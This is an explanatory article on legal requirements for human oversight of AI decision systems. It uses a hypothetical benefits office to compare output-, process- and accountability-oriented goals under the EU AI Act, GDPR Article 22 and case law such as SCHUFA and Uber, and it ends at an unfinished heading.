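# Human-oversight requirements for AI: preventing harm, preserving human agency and assigning accountability

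## What is human oversight of AI, and what is it supposed to achieve?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors an AI system while it runs, or reviews its outputs, and has the power to intervene. Lawyers and researchers call this person the overseer. Many laws now require oversight where software helps make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, who gets credit and who receives welfare payments. The best known is the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Its main safety requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, in categories such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14* summarises one of these requirements, which is that the systems be designed to allow human oversight.

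Current definitions agree on what human oversight involves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes one or more people who monitor a system's operation and output, and who intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions indicate a risk that needs action. They can intervene by correcting a single output, halting the process, escalating a case or retraining the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data protection rules within the EU's own institutions, gives a similar definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), in which at least one operator monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can step in.

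Both definitions make reducing harmful results the purpose of oversight. Many people want a human in the process for other reasons, and an arrangement that serves those reasons may not reduce harmful results.

### A benefits office and three goals

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 claims a month. An AI system reads each file and recommends approval or refusal, and a caseworker must sign each decision before it goes out. One claimant's payslips do not match the income she declared because her employer paid two months' wages late and in one sum. The system recommends refusal. Why does the office want the caseworker's signature?

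Perhaps the reviewer should catch the AI's mistake. He would ring the employer, find out that two months' pay arrived together, and approve the claim. Oversight then has the output-oriented goal of preventing or correcting wrong, unsafe or discriminatory outputs. The office could test whether it works by comparing the number of wrong decisions with and without him.

The human reviewer may instead be there so that the claimant can explain her situation to a person. Under this process-oriented goal, the way the office reaches its decision should preserve human agency, autonomy, dignity and trust, whether or not the result changes. Counting errors would not measure this, so an inspector would have to find out whether claimants got a hearing, whether the person who heard them could act on what they said, and whether they received reasons.

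Oversight can also be meant to secure accountability, so that an identifiable person or organisation answers for the decision, which includes explaining and justifying it. Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it, is narrower. For example, a caseworker who refuses a claim may have to justify the decision to his superior without owing the claimant any money.

The three-part framework comes from Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law at Leiden University. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, an account of her recent work, Fink thinks oversight works best when its goals are defined in advance and matched to tasks that humans perform well. She doubts that humans are good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but they can provide an "ear" for the people a decision affects. She also warns that "human in the loop" can refer to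 an engineer at the training stage, a civil servant who reviews individual outputs, or somebody who can stop the system, and each job requires something different.

### Other ways to divide the reasons

Fink's division is one of several. A common alternative in the legal literature separates the system's performance and safety from values such as legitimacy, accountability, dignity and autonomy. This puts hearing the claimant and answering for the decision in the same category. The difference between them matters in the benefits office, because a letter can name the official responsible for a decision without giving the claimant a chance to speak to anyone.

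Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, start from fairness and identify three contributions a human might make. The first is correcting bias and error. The second is legal accountability, since an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable. The third is empathy, including attention to a person's circumstances. The list resembles Fink's, with empathy in place of process. In their example, a teacher notices that a student keeps underperforming, talks to the student, and learns of a learning disability or of siblings who need care at home. The teacher then extends deadlines or changes the form of assessment. The conversation matters here because it leads to a better decision, so empathy partly serves the output-oriented goal. On a purely process-oriented view, the conversation would have value even if the assessment stayed the same.

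*Humans in the Loop*, by the American legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), gives the longest list, with nine roles that a regulator might want a human to play. Humans may correct errors, act as a backstop when the system breaks down, justify decisions, protect the dignity of the people concerned, or carry the blame. They may also slow the process down, connect the system with its users, keep a job that automation would otherwise remove, or serve as proof that somebody has done something. The first few roles fit Fink's goals, but keeping a job and serving as proof fit none of them, which shows that a legislator can require a human for reasons that have little to do with the people the decision affects. Crootof and colleagues add that one person often fills several roles at once, and that a regulator may want a human even if this makes the system less accurate or slower. Their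 main complaint is that policymakers rarely state which role they want, which makes it impossible to tell whether adding the human worked.

The grouping depends a good deal on the purpose of the person doing it. For example, AlgoSoc's *Designing a ‘fair’ human-in-the-loop* (2025) describes a workshop that the doctoral researchers Isabella Banks and Jacqueline Kernahan ran in Eindhoven. They adopted most of these roles and separated those that prevent unfairness or unequal harm from those they considered legal or purely performative. They kept accuracy, resilience, dignity and useful friction, but excluded giving reasons and legal accountability.

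Fink's work on explanations does not fit neatly into that division. In a February 2025 seminar, summarised in Leiden University's *Do we need a right to a human explanation?* (2025), she offered two grounds for wanting reasons from the state. Reasons let a person challenge a decision with evidence, and being subjected to state power without reasons is dehumanising. An "explainer algorithm" may be enough if the claimant with the late wages needs to know why the office refused her so that she can contest the decision, but a better automated explanation will not help if she is troubled that nobody treated her with empathy. So even the process-oriented goal, taken alone, does not settle whether the office needs a caseworker.

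### In the loop and on the loop

Researchers use the terms for a human's role in a decision inconsistently. They apply "human in the loop" both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose classifying such cases by the person's causal role in the decision. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them.

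The caseworker's signature is a gate, because no recommendation takes effect without it. If the office instead let every recommendation take effect after two days unless the caseworker objected, he would become a switch, able to stop a decision but not needed for it to go ahead. Baum and Laux see this as a change in kind, although an influential scale of automation levels places approval and veto only one step apart. If the caseworker is on sick leave for a week, the signature rule leaves some 250 claimants waiting for their decisions, while the veto window lets some 250 decisions go out that nobody has looked at.

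If a letter requires a caseworker's signature, it cannot go out without one, however carelessly the caseworker signs. The role of a person on the loop who watches and deliberately does nothing is less obvious. On this account, watching makes no causal difference to the letter that goes out, but it still has a function because the person would have stopped a defective one.

The answer also depends on which process is being examined. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route to avoid traffic. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. By the same reasoning, the caseworker is in the loop for the office's decisions, but the system produces its recommendations without him. If he can have the system corrected or switched off, he is on the loop for the recommendations.

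People on the loop also differ in when they intervene, and Baum and Laux distinguish three modes. In synchronous oversight, someone may watch the system live and stop a letter before it takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, someone may read last month's decisions and adjust the system for next month. In anticipatory oversight, someone sets limits before the system runs, such as a rule that it must never recommend refusal where income records conflict, and revises them with experience. A monthly audit comes too late for the woman with the late wages, though it may protect the people who apply after her. If the office held all letters for a review every Friday, the oversight would still be synchronous, because the reviewer could act before the decisions took effect.

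Both positions assume that there is an identifiable decision. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that this assumption fails for AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of small actions. Approving each action defeats the purpose of using an agent, and reviewing patterns afterwards can come too late to prevent harm. They therefore want humans to set rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, as a complement to live intervention.

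### Why a required signature may not amount to oversight

Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight", in the sense of statutes such as the AI Act, for a role "on the loop", in which a person supervises the process from outside. They argue that someone who must act before the process can function is part of it, not an overseer. An overseer must also be systematically prepared and able to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks from the AI system substantially. A person who can veto the system's decisions but has no training, time or information therefore does not qualify.

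A caseworker who clicks "approve" 1,000 times a month without forming a judgment is in the loop but does not oversee anything. A colleague with a veto and the preparation to use it may protect claimants better, even though most decisions are made without her involvement. One person can both take part in decisions and oversee them, and a small office may have nobody else to do it. Baum and Laux allow this but treat it as a design problem. Someone who works inside the process knows it well but is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. One remedy is to have an independent person at another level of the organisation examine the overall pattern of decisions.

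Common usage is looser than Baum and Laux's definition. Under the EDPS definition, a caseworker who reads the file, weighs the recommendation and can depart from it before signing is already an overseer. The choice of definition matters little, provided that nobody treats the signature itself as evidence of review. A drawback of the stricter definition is that it makes risk reduction part of what oversight means, when Baum and Laux concede that there is no agreed standard for how much reduction is "safe enough". It also excludes a caseworker employed chiefly to listen, who may serve a process-oriented goal very well.

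### Whose agency?

People who defend oversight as a protection of "human agency" often leave open which human they mean. The EDPS uses "agency" to mean the overseer's real authority to override the system's output. An operator can have that authority on paper and never use it, for fear of the consequences if the system later proves right, or because the data seem too specialised to question. Fink sees the same gap in accountability. Leiden University reports her view that civil servants may be formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the time or understanding to influence them, which sets them up for failure.

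The claimant's agency is separate from the caseworker's. Corrêa and colleagues find that the specialised literature often ties oversight to autonomy, meaning self-determination. For the woman with the late wages, that would include the chance to give her own account and contest the office's. Crootof and colleagues regard this chance as a core part of a legal system's legitimacy, and note that people can use it only if they know what others have alleged about them. Giving the caseworker more freedom does not automatically give her more, because he could use his discretion to refuse her on a hunch after the system had recommended approval.

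The public's agency is also at stake, and it concerns control over the rules themselves, such as what counts as income, how many wrong refusals are tolerable, and whether the office should use such a system at all. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS presents the episode as a failure of operators' authority, and notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. But such advisers do not review individual grades. They lacked a say over the rule, and would still have lacked it if a person had been free to approve or reject each student's result.

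### How one arrangement can succeed and fail

Suppose that 30 of the office's refusals in one month rest on misread income records. A careful reviewer finds 25 of them, which is excellent work if judged by outputs, but she speaks to none of the claimants, so they have had no hearing. Her colleague signs all 30 without reading them. Because his name is on every letter, the office can point to someone who answers for the decisions, but he could not explain any of them.

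A third caseworker telephones everyone the system has marked for refusal. He lets them talk, takes notes, and writes out the reasons in plain language. He also trusts the system's reading of the files and never spots an error, so all 30 wrong refusals go out. Some claimants would call these hearings a sham, and whether they are right depends largely on whether he was willing to change the result if he saw a reason to. If he was, they received a person who listened, an explanation, and specific reasons they could contest, which is much of what the process-oriented goal is meant to provide. The EDPS, however, counts human involvement as "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions, and as "effective" only if it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, so by that standard his calls achieved nothing.

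## Which goal does the EU AI Act set for human oversight?

The EU AI Act sets an output-oriented goal. Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce the risks that high-risk systems pose to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. That provision does not mention the claimant's autonomy or her chance to speak to someone. However, "fundamental rights" may be broad enough to include her dignity, and most of the accompanying duties require only that oversight be possible, whether or not it prevents harm.

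### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides the work between a provider and a deployer. The provider builds an AI system or commissions someone else to build it, and then markets it or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the benefits office, the software company is the provider, the office is the deployer and the caseworker is the overseer.

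Article 14 has five paragraphs in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act as of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they have suitable interface tools and people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use.

The aim in paragraph 2 covers risks from the system's intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act's definition of that term includes misuse that results from predictable human behaviour, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. If the company sells its system as a way of deciding which files to read first, and busy caseworkers predictably treat a low ranking as a reason to refuse, the company has to plan for that too. Paragraph 2 adds that oversight matters particularly where risks persist even though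 the system meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, so oversight is one safeguard among several. Similarly, according to Leiden University, Fink thinks that an organisation should not treat a human in the loop as an excuse to relax its other safeguards.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, for example by preventing a caseworker from confirming a refusal until he has opened the payslips. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of every twentieth refusal. In both cases, the provider chooses the measure before the system goes on the market.

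Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- to remain aware of automation bias;
- to interpret the output correctly;
- to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene, or to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

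The item on automation bias may not prevent the bias, because an overseer can be aware of a tendency to rely on the system and still rely on it.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this puts two people in the loop. Nothing else in Article 14 requires a human to approve each decision, so a person on the loop with a veto could be enough for the benefits office.

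The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can have very serious consequences for the person concerned. The Act still prohibits police who use identification on recorded material, rather than live footage, from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

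### Who must do what, and who can be fined?

Article 14 describes the properties a high-risk AI system must have. Article 16(a), as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems comply with the section containing Article 14.

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, although paragraph 3 leaves them free to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures.

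The two sets of duties depend on each other. An office that disciplines anyone who presses the software's override button has not met its duties as deployer, even though the provider may have met its own. If the office gives its caseworkers full authority but the software never shows them which income records it used, the failure is probably the provider's. Fink's 2026 commentary on Article 14 groups the requirements by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment, none of which a single organisation fully controls.

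Providers and deployers face the same scale of fines. Under the version of the Act in Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*, a provider that breaches its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act Decoded*, an overview by the law firm Steptoe, places breaches by deployers of high-risk systems in the same tier. Member states write the detailed penalty rules and may also use warnings and other non-monetary measures.

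The Act's penalties apply to "operators", which it defines as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The caseworker is none of these when he oversees a system as an employee, so he cannot be fined under the Act for a careless signature. His employer may still discipline him, and other laws may hold him responsible for the decision.

The Act also serves accountability insofar as it identifies the organisations that must answer for the oversight arrangements. It does not settle who compensates a claimant for a wrong refusal. Corrêa and colleagues note that the Act does not directly regulate liability, and the Commission has since withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive.

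Corrêa and colleagues also argue that the division of duties may put accountability in the wrong place. The provider selects the oversight measures but may know little about the office that will use them, and the Act does not require the two to cooperate beforehand. An office might want caseworkers to form their own view of a claim before they see the recommendation. If the software displays the recommendation as soon as the file opens, the office cannot easily arrange this, even though it has to make oversight work. Providers must monitor their systems after sale and can learn about such problems from deployers, but by then the system is already making recommendations about real claims. Corrêa and colleagues propose that providers and deployers discuss oversight before first use, and that providers build interfaces that let the deployer decide when the human steps in.

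### The evidence for an output-oriented goal

The wording of paragraph 2 is the best evidence, and the Act supports it by defining "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Reducing risk therefore means making harm less likely or less severe, and an inspector could in principle measure progress towards that aim.

The five abilities support the same conclusion, because all of them concern the overseer's relation to the system. A caseworker could have all five without ever speaking to a claimant, listening to her account or giving her reasons. Similarly, the two-person check guards against false matches and does not require either person to contact whoever the system has identified.

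This matches researchers' definitions. Langer (2026), summarising a seminar on the subject, equates mitigating risks with detecting errors, malfunctions or inadequate outputs.

An output-oriented goal covers more than factual mistakes. Corrêa and colleagues argue that oversight must also address unlawful discrimination, since freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law. If the benefits system misreads irregular wages more often for women than for men, an overseer who notices the pattern is serving the purpose of Article 14. To notice it, the overseer needs some knowledge of who the claimants are and how they live, which training on the software alone would not provide.

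The drafting history gives the output-oriented reading some further support, because the legislators wrote a provision about risk even though a well-known autonomy rationale was available. The non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by an expert group the Commission had set up, connected human oversight with human autonomy, as did a Commission white paper in 2020. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the Act does not explicitly make autonomy an objective of oversight.

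In *Human Control over Automation*, the legal scholar Riikka Koulu (2020) examined EU policy documents from this earlier period. She argued that their emphasis on oversight reflected broader fears of losing control, and that they ignored existing research on how poorly humans control automated systems. She also warned that a legal duty of oversight would be much harder to challenge than a policy recommendation. If she is right, policymakers may have first favored oversight as a way to preserve human agency, and the Act may have kept it with the aim of preventing harm. That would explain why the Act's goal is clear but its provisions for achieving it are rather thin.

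### Can "fundamental rights" include dignity and autonomy?

The argument for a process-oriented reading begins with the same paragraph. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects human dignity in its first article, and Article 14 refers to risks to fundamental rights without excluding any of them. Paragraph 2 also covers risks that emerge when a system "is used", a wider category than risks from incorrect outputs. If it is degrading for a claimant to lose her income before any person has considered her situation, using the system has harmed her dignity even if the refusal was correct. Oversight should then aim to reduce that harm as well.

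Other parts of the Act make this reading more plausible. Article 1 lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the Act's purposes. Recital 27, in the Act's preamble, repeats the principles of the 2019 Guidelines and explains human agency and oversight partly in terms of respect for dignity and personal autonomy.

But recitals help courts interpret a law and do not themselves create duties. The purposes in Article 1 also include a better internal market and support for innovation, so a provider cannot work out from the phrase "human-centric" alone what an overseer must do. Paragraph 4 is a bigger difficulty, because none of the five abilities it lists involves the claimant. At least one probably would if the legislators had meant the overseer to protect her dignity through the way the office treats her.

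At most, this argument seems to establish that dignity is one of the interests that oversight should protect from harm. A provider would then have to consider whether its system humiliates people. The provider or the deployer might have caseworkers telephone claimants before refusing them, or might equally choose a different safeguard. Under Article 14, the conversation would have value because it reduces a risk, which is different from a right to be heard regardless of the effect.

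Corrêa and colleagues reach a similar result for empathy. They think empathy should guide how providers and deployers carry out Article 14, but find that the Act only partly supports it because the Act does not safeguard the time an overseer has. For example, a caseworker with three minutes for each file cannot learn much about why somebody's wages arrived late.

### A duty to make oversight possible

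A third reading is based on what the Act requires in practice. The system must be one that people "can" effectively oversee, and the overseer must be "enabled" to understand it and intervene. Article 14 sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of overrides. Suppose two benefits offices buy the same software and give their staff the same training, but caseworkers in the first office catch 25 of 30 wrong refusals while those in the second catch none. Nothing in the text of Article 14 states that the second office has fallen below a required level of performance.

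The caseworker who telephones every claimant but never spots an error may be trained, have authority to depart from the recommendation, and know where the override button is. If so, his office could satisfy Article 26(2) even though all 30 wrong refusals go out. His calls, however valuable to the claimants, would make no obvious difference to whether the office complied.

This reading is compatible with an output-oriented goal. A law that requires cars to have working brakes is meant to reduce crashes, but a manufacturer complies by fitting the brakes, even if drivers fail to use them. Similarly, Article 14 specifies what providers must build, in the hope that overseers will use it.

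The word "effectively" limits this reading. If trained caseworkers using the system as instructed almost never notice its errors, it is hard to argue that people can effectively oversee it. Poor results would then be evidence of a defective design, although the Act does not specify how poor they must be. According to the position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025), compliance tests could range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works.

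Deployers also have some duties to act, including assigning the overseer and monitoring the system's operation. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use. A caseworker who discovers that the system regularly misreads late wages could trigger this duty by reporting the error to his superiors. The duty applies to the system as a whole and would not automatically reverse the refusals already sent.

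The Act is less clear about whether deployers must give overseers enough time. Corrêa and colleagues criticise it for containing no such requirement. "Necessary support" in Article 26(2) could reasonably include time, since training and authority are of little use to someone who has no time to read the file. But the phrase is vague enough for a deployer to argue that a help desk and a manual are sufficient.

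The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. Corrêa and colleagues relied partly on this duty when they described how well-informed overseers had to be. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the Act to weaken this duty, which now requires only measures to support the development of AI literacy. The separate requirement that overseers of high-risk systems have competence and training therefore matters more.

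### What can the affected person demand?

Article 14 does not give the woman with the late wages a right to have a human decide her claim, or guarantee that an overseer will look at her file. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary published by In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides on employees' pay rises. The overseer checks only that the overall results stay within a defined level of parity and does not examine individual decisions. Any right to human intervention in the woman's case would have to come from another law, such as Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

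Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system from Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, to make or help make decisions about them. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits.

She may also have a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, several conditions must hold:

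- the deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal effects on her or affects her to a similarly significant degree;
- she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights;
- no exception in EU or national law applies, and no other EU law already gives her the right.

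A refusal of benefits has legal effects, and the condition about harm depends on how the person refused sees the effect. A caseworker's signature on the letter does not change this, because a decision can be based on a system's output even when a person signs it. The signature also does not exempt the office from the Act's main requirements. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports the Commission's view that human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

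If she qualifies, the office must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. She might learn that the system compared her payslips with her declared income and treated the difference as undeclared earnings. She could then show that her employer paid late. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively.

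However, Article 86 does not require the office to reconsider, nor does it require a person to write the explanation or discuss it with her. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, the article will probably have limited practical effect, since it covers only certain high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the equivalent right in the GDPR. Article 86 comes closer to a process-oriented goal than anything in Article 14, but it does not give her a hearing.

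### When do these rules apply?

The oversight duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those that fall under EU product safety laws, such as AI in medical devices. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

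Older systems get more time. If a bank puts a credit-scoring system into service before the new date and never significantly changes its design, the duties may never apply to it. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a benefits office that bought its software this year could have almost four years before Article 14 applies to it.

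The oversight duties may be narrower for some products than Article 14 suggests. The amended Act allows the Commission to limit certain requirements, including human oversight, where a product safety law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

It is doubtful whether a claimant could successfully demand an explanation under Article 86 today. The Omnibus did not postpone the article, so it kept its original starting date of 2 August 2026, which the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) had announced to consumers. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Read literally, the exemption for older systems also seems to cover the whole Act apart from its prohibitions.

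Article 14 therefore has no enforcement record. No authority has yet fined a provider for a system that people could not effectively oversee, and no court has decided whether "necessary support" includes time or whether "fundamental rights" makes dignity part of the aim. Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements for those systems to later guidelines.

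## What do rights to a human decision or human review require?

The woman with the late wages has a stronger claim to human intervention under data protection law than under the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that software makes on its own. Where it allows them, the person affected can ask for a human to step in. But if a caseworker played a real part in the decision to refuse her, Article 22 usually doesn't protect her.

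### The rule, its exceptions and its safeguards

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal effect on them, such as a refusal of benefits, or a similarly significant effect. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody objects, although the wording suggests that people must invoke the right themselves.

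The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. A bank might rely on the contract exception for a small online loan, while a benefits office would normally need legislation. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

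An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list these safeguards for decisions that legislation authorises, which are the ones most likely to matter to a benefits claimant. In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that the authorising law must provide at least the same safeguards. Recital 71, in the GDPR's non-binding preamble, also mentions an explanation of the decision, but Article 22 does not.

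A human can review a decision before or after it is made. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) explains that review beforehand keeps a decision outside the prohibition, whereas review afterwards is a safeguard that the affected person has to request. She summarises guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, under which the reviewer in both cases needs the authority and competence to change the result and should consider more than the system's output. Levitina adds that a human has to hear any challenge, because it would make little sense for another automated system to make the final decision.

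### Do the safeguards protect the process or the result?

The safeguards seem process-oriented because they apply whether or not there has been a mistake. A claimant can demand human intervention even when a refusal is correct, and an office whose software never errs still needs one of the exceptions. The rights to express a view and to contest the decision also let the claimant take part, which nothing in Article 14 of the AI Act does.

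Rights to human review can improve decisions. If a claimant explains that her employer paid two months' wages at once, a fact the system did not have, a caseworker who can change the result may then approve her claim. But this helps only the people who ask. If 30 refusals in a month are based on misread records and six of those claimants request a review, even a perfect reviewer will leave 24 errors uncorrected.

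The CJEU said Article 22 is meant to protect people against the particular risks that automated processing poses to their rights and freedoms, including discrimination. This sounds much like the AI Act's output-oriented aim, but the Court relied mainly on measures other than human intervention to reduce errors. Its list of safeguards starts with appropriate statistical methods and technical and organisational steps to minimise and correct mistakes, then adds the rights to human intervention, to a hearing and to challenge the decision. An office therefore cannot defend an unreliable system by pointing out that claimants may ask for human intervention afterwards.

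### How much human involvement takes a decision outside the rule?

Because Article 22 covers only "solely" automated decisions, an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee click on every recommendation. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a legal report for London Councils, notes that under data protection law, human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is a compliance task in its own right.

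A hurried human decision can leave a claimant with fewer rights under Article 22 than a fully automated one. Suppose a caseworker spends ten minutes on a file, forms an independent view and wrongly refuses the claim. If the caseworker's involvement was meaningful, the claimant cannot use Article 22 to demand another look, although she may have an ordinary right of appeal. If the software alone had refused the claim, the office would have owed her human intervention and a chance to contest the decision.

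The claimant may never find out which kind of decision she received. Levitina warns that organisations may classify a decision as partly human and then not tell the people affected about the automation, which makes it almost impossible for them to detect breaches. She also criticises the GDPR for holding organisations responsible for human review without setting quality requirements for reviewers. Without such requirements, the claimant has to accept whichever reviewer the office provides.

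Regulators have responded by looking at what reviewers actually do. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warned that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. The EDPS goes further and proposes presuming that a decision is automated wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating.

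The EDPS does not offer this presumption as an interpretation of the law, and it would be hard to apply. A caseworker who agrees with 98% of recommendations may be rubber-stamping them, or the system may be right 98% of the time. To tell which, an inspector would have to find out what she did with the files, such as whether she opened the payslips before confirming a refusal.

### SCHUFA: a score that others draw strongly on

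SCHUFA is a private German company that gives businesses information on people's creditworthiness, including scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and the court that heard her appeal referred the case to the CJEU.

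The CJEU held that a score with a "determining role" in a lender's decision is itself an automated decision under Article 22. It relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It did not examine how carefully anyone at the lender had read the application.

The Court wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule by splitting a decision between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the bank generally would not have the information to explain it.

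The holding mainly serves the process-oriented goal, since it requires the company that knows how the score was produced to explain it, provide human intervention and hear challenges. The Court did not find that OQ's score was wrong or that she should have received the loan. It also left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

The ruling applies less clearly to the benefits office. If caseworkers refuse nearly everyone the software marks for refusal, its recommendation seems to play a determining role too. But the CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, and the gap it wanted to close arose because the lender and the scoring company were separate. A court examining a single office might instead ask whether the caseworkers' involvement was meaningful. If it was not, Article 22 would apply anyway.

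### Passenger records: checking every match

The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned an EU directive on air passengers' booking data. Airlines send the data to national passenger information units, which search them automatically for possible links to terrorism or serious crime. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that the directive requires any positive match to be reviewed individually by non-automated means. The reviewing official is in the loop because the unit may not pass on a match for further action until someone has checked it.

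This review had already stopped many false suspicions. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 officials rejected the matches for at least five out of six people the automated search identified. That rate also shows how poor the search was, but not how many of the confirmed matches were wrong.

The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly and required substantive human review. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), national law must set clear and precise rules for human checks so that the review prevents discriminatory results and keeps false matches from reaching the authorities. If the official and the system disagree, the official's result prevails. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* adds that officials need objective criteria for verifying a match. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human intervention, partly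 because it might be impossible to understand why such a system had selected someone.

The review is largely meant to get the result right. The official does not meet the passenger or hear her side, and the passenger may not know that anyone reviewed her data. Other parts of the judgment serve accountability and fair process by requiring that the units document their reviews and that people learn enough to decide whether to go to court.

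Corrêa and colleagues cite both the passenger-records judgment and SCHUFA as authority for a link between human intervention and fair decisions. The passenger-records judgment supports that link better because it concerned what a human reviewer should achieve, whereas SCHUFA concerned whether a score counts as a decision.

### Uber: proving that a human decided

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what a company must show when it claims that humans made a decision. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud after its software detected suspicious activity. The drivers wanted information about the automated decision-making behind the deactivations. Uber replied that specialists in its risk team had investigated, and that two of them had to agree before it permanently deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted in 2021 that the decisions were not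 solely automated.

The appeal court disagreed because Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. It treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions with significant effects on the drivers, and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the logic behind them.

This holding also serves the process-oriented goal, because drivers who know why they lost their accounts can dispute the reasons. The court did not decide that they were innocent of fraud. The ruling also supports accountability because Uber had to substantiate its claim that humans were involved. In the benefits office, a log of 1,000 clicks and a rule that two caseworkers must agree would probably not be enough without evidence of what the caseworkers examined and what they were free to change.

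### How the UK, Canada and California deal with the threshold

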